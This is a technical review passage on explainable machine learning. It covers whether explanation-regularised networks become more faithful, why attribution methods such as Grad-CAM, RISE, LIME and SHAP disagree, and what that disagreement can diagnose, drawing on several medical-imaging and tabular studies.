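Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compare two differently trained networks on both localisation and deletion tests. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training. The other added Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, a loss that needs no tumour outlines and asks only that the Grad-CAM map move with the image. If training crops and flips a scan, the new map should match the old map cropped and flipped in the same way. For scan $x_i$ with transformation $T_i$ and Grad-CAM map $g_i$, the loss is

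$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\,g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\,g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The sum runs over all the scans in the batch, so the loss also pushes the map away from other scans' maps. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss had a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25.

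The team split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.6 ± 1.9 | 94.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.2 ± 3.8 | 36.0 ± 4.0 |
| Mass share (%) | 11.2 ± 1.6 | 18.0 ± 2.7 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
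| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

IROF divides each scan into 70 regions and removes them one by one in order of their average attribution. The two localisation scores rose clearly, but the three faithfulness scores changed in different directions or stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that a map can match the tumour more closely without becoming more faithful in general, and they draw no firm conclusions from the small differences.

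The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37. This would happen if the second network gave higher probabilities to partly hidden scans but its maps ranked the pixels about as well as before. The changes are also no larger than the variation between groups of patients.

The results for each tumour type suggest that the scores depend heavily on how the networks respond to hidden scans. With ordinary training, meningiomas scored 0.96 on insertion and 0.69 on deletion, while pituitary tumours scored 0.43 and 0.07. This is probably because the network tends to classify a mostly hidden scan as a meningioma, which raises both curves for that class and lowers them for the others. With the consistency loss, both scores fell for meningiomas, to 0.90 and 0.41, while insertion for gliomas rose from 0.81 to 0.92. Perhaps the second network's default prediction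 had shifted towards glioma, in which case part of the change in these scores is unrelated to the maps.

The localisation scores have a different weakness, because they are computed from the same Grad-CAM maps that the loss trains, those of the network's last convolutional stage. The loss doesn't reward overlap with the tumour, so the higher scores don't just show that the network met its training target. But without maps from an explanation method that wasn't used in training, nobody can tell whether the network came to rely more on the tumour or whether only its Grad-CAM maps changed.

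There is reason to doubt that the network trained with the consistency loss relied mainly on the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right about 94% of the time, but this one scored only 12.7% on the pointing game and 5.1% on mass share. The low scores may be partly because small tumours are hard to hit with a coarse map. But Akter and colleagues cite earlier work on the same dataset showing that a model can predict the tumour type from the parts of the scan outside the tumour, partly because of how people chose the slices.

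The study used one dataset, one network design, one explainer and one random seed, so the five groups show how results vary between patients but not between training runs. Some random crops kept as little as 8% of a scan, which can exclude the tumour, and it is not obvious what a consistent map should look like in that case.

The study also didn't measure consistency, the property that the loss trains; it only showed a few maps of original and flipped scans. We therefore can't be sure that the maps became more consistent, and the better localisation could have come from some other effect of the extra loss. Akter and colleagues ask that future studies measure the trained property directly and report it separately from localisation and reliance.

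## What agreement between explainers shows

Two explainers can agree by producing similar maps for the same network, or by both scoring one network higher than another. If Akter's team had checked their brain-tumour networks with RISE as well as Grad-CAM, and RISE had also given the second network a higher mass share, the explainers would have agreed in the second sense, but their maps could still have differed.

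These invented figures show similar improvements without similar maps. The image is an X-ray with four regions, and each map adds up to 1:

| Map | Upper lungs | Lower lungs | Token | Corner | Mass share in lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, before guidance | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM, after | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| RISE, before | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
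| RISE, after | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Both explainers show a large improvement. But after training, Grad-CAM puts most of the attribution on the upper lungs and RISE puts most of it on the lower lungs. The rank correlation between the two maps is −0.6.

The two changes in score can be used to check whether guidance moved the network towards the lungs, and Friedrich's and Dembinsky's teams compared explainers this way. But a radiologist who wants to know which part of one patient's lungs led to the diagnosis needs the maps themselves to agree, or a good reason to trust one of them. Similar maps for the guided network aren't evidence of improvement by themselves, because the maps may have been just as similar before training.

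### How much a second explainer adds

Suppose a network is equally likely to rely on the object or on a shortcut. A held-out explainer's map looks right 90% of the time if the network relies on the object and 30% of the time if it relies on the shortcut. If the map looks right, the probability that the network relies on the object is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3}=0.75.$$

A map that looks right is three times as likely in the first case, so it raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. A second explainer with the same rates and independent errors raises them to 9:1, or 90%. If the two explainers always err together, the first result already determines the second, so the probability stays at 75%, as it would with ten such explainers.

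| Result | Chance if the network relies on the object | Chance if it relies on the shortcut | Probability that it relies on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map looks right | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Two look right, independent errors | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Two look right, partly shared errors | 0.855 | 0.18 | 83% |
| Two look right, errors always shared | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| First looks right, second wrong, independent errors | 0.09 | 0.21 | 30% |
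| Training explainer's map looks right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |

(In the third row, once the first map looks right, the second does so 95% of the time for the object and 60% for the shortcut.)

The training explainer in the last row looks right 95% of the time in either case, so its result adds no information. The probability stays at 50% with that result alone, and at 75% when one held-out explainer also gives a good result. Real training explainers probably provide some information, but their error rates on ordinary networks may not hold for a network trained on their maps.

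Experiments with planted shortcuts could replace these invented rates with measured ones. A team could train many networks whose reliance on a shortcut is known, then count how often each explainer looks right and how often pairs of explainers are wrong together. Friedrich's comparison, with seven networks on each dataset, is far too small to estimate these rates.

### Why explainers err together

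Explainers that use the same derivatives can fail for the same reason. In the two-feature example, input gradients and gradient times input both missed the shortcut because the derivative was zero. Perturbation-based explainers can also fail together if they use the same fill value. If grey patches raise a network's disease score, RISE and occlusion will both produce distorted maps when they use a grey fill.

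Scores can also share an error when the maps don't, for instance if the outline of the lungs includes part of the token. A shortcut inside the marked region, such as traces of the scanner on the lungs, causes a similar problem. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) plants artifacts in images, including watermarks and a blur outside a central circle, and defines an "effective region" that contains every pixel the artifact could affect. For a texture or colour cast over the whole picture, this region would be the whole picture, so any map would fall inside it. Adding more explainers doesn't help, because the missing information isn't about location.

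*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which concerns detecting disease from poultry sounds, warns that constant background noise can produce high agreement between explainers, which can be mistaken for robust evidence. The explainers may still be right, since the model may really use the noise. Their agreement would then be a reason to think the maps are faithful to the model, but not that the noise is related to disease. The paper also criticizes measures of consensus because they usually don't test whether the agreement is greater than chance.

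### How often explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the usual starting point on this topic. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Nearly all thought the raw attribution values of different explainers weren't comparable.

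Krishna's team compared six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), input gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They applied them to models including a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news sentences, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

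Two explainers can score high on agreement by chance when a dataset has few features. One measure of agreement is the share of the top five features that two explainers have in common. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two sets of five share at least three, and the lowest possible score is 0.6. Random rankings average 0.71, so a score of 0.7 would be no evidence of agreement.

On the tabular data, input gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. All four methods are gradient-based, so methods from the same family can produce different attributions. Picard's analysis of linear models suggests that the pairs disagree because the first measures sensitivity to changes in a feature, while the second measures the effect of setting it to zero.

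For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a limited number of regions, while the other two ranked individual pixels, so these figures don't show that perturbation-based explainers are more consistent in general. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between explainers. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite explainer, or didn't know what to do.

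*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that look for attacks in network traffic. The researchers compared 66 pairs of configurations on each of four datasets. The configurations differed in the classifier, the explainer or its settings. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 when applied to the same neural network.

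In that study, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations above 0.91 on two datasets and 0.971 on a third. DeepLIFT compares a network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, and both methods explained the same network and chose their reference inputs by the same rule. Average agreement among explainers was 0.217 with standard settings and 0.366 with settings designed to follow the rules of network traffic. Those settings may have made the explanations more accurate, but shared assumptions could have raised agreement without improving accuracy.

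Differences between models can look like differences between explainers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares, across 20 datasets, pairs of models that make the same predictions. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. For 200 people whose income logistic regression and XGBoost predicted identically, sex was sometimes among the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. Both explanations can be correct, because the models reach the same prediction in different ways.

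*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) finds something similar for networks that predict people's judgements of whether images are authentic. Grad-CAM and LIME maps were consistent within one architecture, but agreement between architectures was only low to moderate. The study suggests that Grad-CAM maps may correlate highly partly because they are smooth, since enlarging a coarse map spreads similar values over large areas. Two explainers can therefore correlate well partly because both produce smooth maps.

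### Stability depends on the explainer

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explainer. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays into five classes, first adjusting only the new layers and then fine-tuning more of each network. They measured stability by how little a network's attribution maps changed between the two phases. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly after both phases, so the changes in the maps could not be due to corrected mistakes.

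The explainers were LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with a different weighting of the derivatives. For the main measure, IoU, the team kept the pixels above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the kept areas. They also correlated the full maps:

| Explainer and measure | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, IoU | 0.699 | 0.519 | 0.777 |
| Grad-CAM++, IoU | 0.690 | 0.383 | 0.643 |
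| LayerCAM, correlation | 0.368 | 0.403 | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM++, correlation | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.386 |

By IoU, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. The paper focuses on this reversal, but the choice of measure matters even more. With either explainer, the correlations rank the three networks in the reverse order of the IoUs, possibly because IoU favours broad maps. Two random maps that each cover 80% of an image have an expected IoU of about 0.67, compared with 0.11 if each covers 20%.

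Elangovan and Ting argue against relying on one well-chosen explainer, because there is no accepted rule for matching explainers to networks. They also argue that explanations need to be stable even when accuracy is, because clinicians need explanations they can trust as well as correct answers. They partly accept the objection that explainers should be expected to disagree because they measure different things, and say this is why a general claim needs more than one explainer.

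Their main point holds even though they tested only two closely related explainers, because a single reversal is enough to refute the idea that stability depends only on the network. The case for their advice to prefer DenseNet201 is much weaker. Its IoUs of 0.699 and 0.690 are nearly equal, but each compares earlier and later maps from the same explainer, so the LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps could still look quite different from each other. Stability is also not necessarily good here, because fine-tuning changes a network, and a faithful map should change if the network relies on different evidence.

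### Training for agreement

If disagreement is a nuisance, one response is to train it away. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a loss that rewards two explainers for agreeing on each input. In effect, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}}-\lambda\big(\mu\,s+(1-\mu)\,p\big),$$

where $s$ is the rank correlation between the two explanations, $p$ is the ordinary correlation between their values, and $\mu$ sets the balance. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement, but its description and results imply a minus.)

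The loss includes two explainers, input gradients and integrated gradients, and leaves out LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. The models were small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets with six or seven features.

On the California Housing data, the main measure was the share of feature pairs that two explainers ranked in the same order, which is 50% by chance. With $\lambda=0.5$, agreement between the explainers used in the loss rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2% on this dataset and from 81.3% to 80.1% on another, and barely changed on the third.

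Agreement also increased for SmoothGrad and LIME, so training changed more than the two explanations it optimised. The team suspected that the networks had become more linear, because a gradient that stays constant along the path used for integrated gradients equals its average over that path. The networks had become more linear, but a standard penalty on large parameters also made networks more linear and hardly improved agreement, so linearity alone doesn't explain the result.

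Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether training for agreement had made the explainers uninformative. They added one random feature for every real one and counted how often at least one random feature appeared in an explainer's top five. After the training, this rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, compared with more than 98% for a random ranking. Their conclusion that the training did not corrupt the explanations seems right for most of the results, although the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on the housing data.

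This check can't detect reliance on a shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the label and random features don't. The loss also contains no information about which features are right. In the two-feature example, the gradient and its average are identical for the straight-line model, which still relies mostly on the shortcut. As with any trained property, agreement after training mainly shows that the training worked. Agreement training could help people notice the shortcut, since both explainers would now show it, but the loss doesn't penalize the network for using it.

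### Weighting RISE by its similarity to Grad-CAM

Some systems combine several maps into one and give more weight to those that agree. Suresha and SH (2025), in *TriggerNet*, do this for networks that detect red palm mite damage on leaves. They combine Grad-CAM, RISE and two other methods, and weight the RISE map by its cosine similarity to the Grad-CAM map:

$$w_{\text{RISE}}=\cos(\text{Grad-CAM map},\ \text{RISE map}).$$

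The system weights the RISE map by its similarity to the Grad-CAM map, so a similarity of 0.2 gives RISE a weight of 0.2. The system also has a loss that trains Grad-CAM maps to overlap with masks of symptoms such as yellowing. Grad-CAM is therefore part of the training objective, and RISE could have been used to check it. But the RISE map counts least when it differs most from the Grad-CAM map, which is when it might reveal a problem.

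Suresha and SH report that the combined maps beat the individual methods, particularly on coverage and similarity between maps. But a combined map contains the individual ones, so it is bound to resemble them somewhat. The system also flags images where RISE repeatedly highlights the background, a pattern they call "saliency drift". This feature is more useful because it keeps the disagreement visible for someone to investigate.

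*Fusion-CAM* (2026) also treats agreement as a sign of quality. It takes the higher of two values at pixels where its maps agree and averages them where they don't. This may produce clearer pictures, but anyone using the maps as evidence should look at the unmerged versions.

### Attribution scores and circuit analysis

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attribution maps with a different kind of analysis. They trained two sizes each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa to detect biased news sentences, with and without a loss that pushes attention toward the words experts had marked as biased. The loss uses the last layer's attention from CLS, a special position the model uses to classify the sentence.

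Three explainers were scored by AUC, with the marked words as the positive cases. The explainers were the CLS attention itself, attention rollout, and gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies the CLS attention by its derivative.

They then looked for a circuit, a small set of components that carries most of the signal. They hid the marked words, restored the original activity of 30 attention heads (the parts that pass information between words), and measured how much of the usual difference between biased and unbiased sentences came back. This fraction is called retention. The table shows each result without and then with the attention loss:

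| Model | CLS attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 → 0.476 | 0.497 → 0.506 | 0.583 → 0.566 | 0.565 → 0.566 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 → 0.487 | 0.515 → 0.496 | 0.621 → 0.535 | 0.921 → 0.414 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 → 0.575 | 0.426 → 0.465 | 0.687 → 0.674 | 0.287 → 0.487 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 → 0.512 | 0.484 → 0.522 | 0.620 → 0.661 | 0.071 → 0.032 |

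For RoBERTa-large, the maps improved according to all three explainers, but retention, already close to zero, fell further. For RoBERTa-base, retention rose, but the maps improved according to some explainers and not others. In both BERT models, even the score for the attention used in training, which the loss was meant to improve, got worse on the test sentences.

The three explainers are not independent of training. All of them use the last layer's attention, and the team chose $\lambda$ partly by the gradient-weighted score on validation data. For BERT-base, that score rose from 0.623 to 0.658 on the validation data but fell from 0.583 to 0.566 on the test sentences.

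Retention can also mislead, because training changes its denominator, the full difference in predicted probability. For BERT-large, the part of that difference that the 30 heads restored grew from 0.015 to 0.026 after training. Retention still fell from 0.921 to 0.414, because the full difference grew proportionally more, from 0.016 to 0.063.

Chen and colleagues found no consistent relation between attribution scores and retention across the eight versions, and recommend measuring both. Retention mainly shows whether a few components can reproduce the model's behaviour. A model could rely on exactly the right words while spreading the computation over hundreds of attention heads, so low retention doesn't contradict a plausible attribution map.

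### What disagreement can diagnose

When an improvement appears with the explainer used in training but not with several held-out ones, this suggests that training may have changed the attribution maps more than it changed what the model relies on. This isn't proof, because the held-out explainers may be too noisy or too coarse to detect a real change.

Disagreement can also expose a faulty explainer if people know what the right map looks like. *Explanation Bias is a Product* used artificial texts with random labels, so no position in the text should have mattered more than another. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the explainer whose preferred positions differed most from the others', usually the plain gradient, was also the furthest from an even spread. For preferences between words or punctuation marks, the explainer that differed most was also the least even in four of the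 six combinations.

This gives some reason to suspect an explainer that disagrees with the rest, but it doesn't justify trusting the features that most explainers highlight. The explainers that differed least were not clearly the least biased. In the two-feature example, a majority vote among input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients would give the wrong answer by two to one.

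Two maps can also disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to different assumptions, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a classifier uses only the token, and the token appears in every X-ray that shows diseased lungs and no others. A version of SHAP that replaces hidden features with fixed values from a healthy X-ray gives all the credit to the token. A version that replaces them with values that usually accompany the visible features splits the credit equally between the token and the lungs, because seeing diseased lungs is enough to predict the token. The second version correctly describes what each feature reveals about the output, but someone checking whether the classifier relies on a shortcut needs the first.

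The survey says that asking which explanation is correct is usually the wrong question, since the answer depends on the assumptions a person prefers. That is reasonable for two general-purpose maps, but we can definitely answer whether removing the token changes the diagnosis once we specify what replaces it. Faithfulness tests also need to be specific. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), they can conflict because "faithfulness" doesn't specify which claim about the model a test should check.

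Once a team has ruled out mask noise and different output scores as the cause of a disagreement, it can test the disputed region directly. If Grad-CAM highlights the lungs and RISE highlights the token, the team can cover the token with several fills and paste it into X-rays that lack one. If the diagnosis consistently changes with the token's presence, the network relies on it, even if every other explainer highlights the lungs. If covering the token changes nothing, the team should check for a redundant second token before ruling out reliance on the token.
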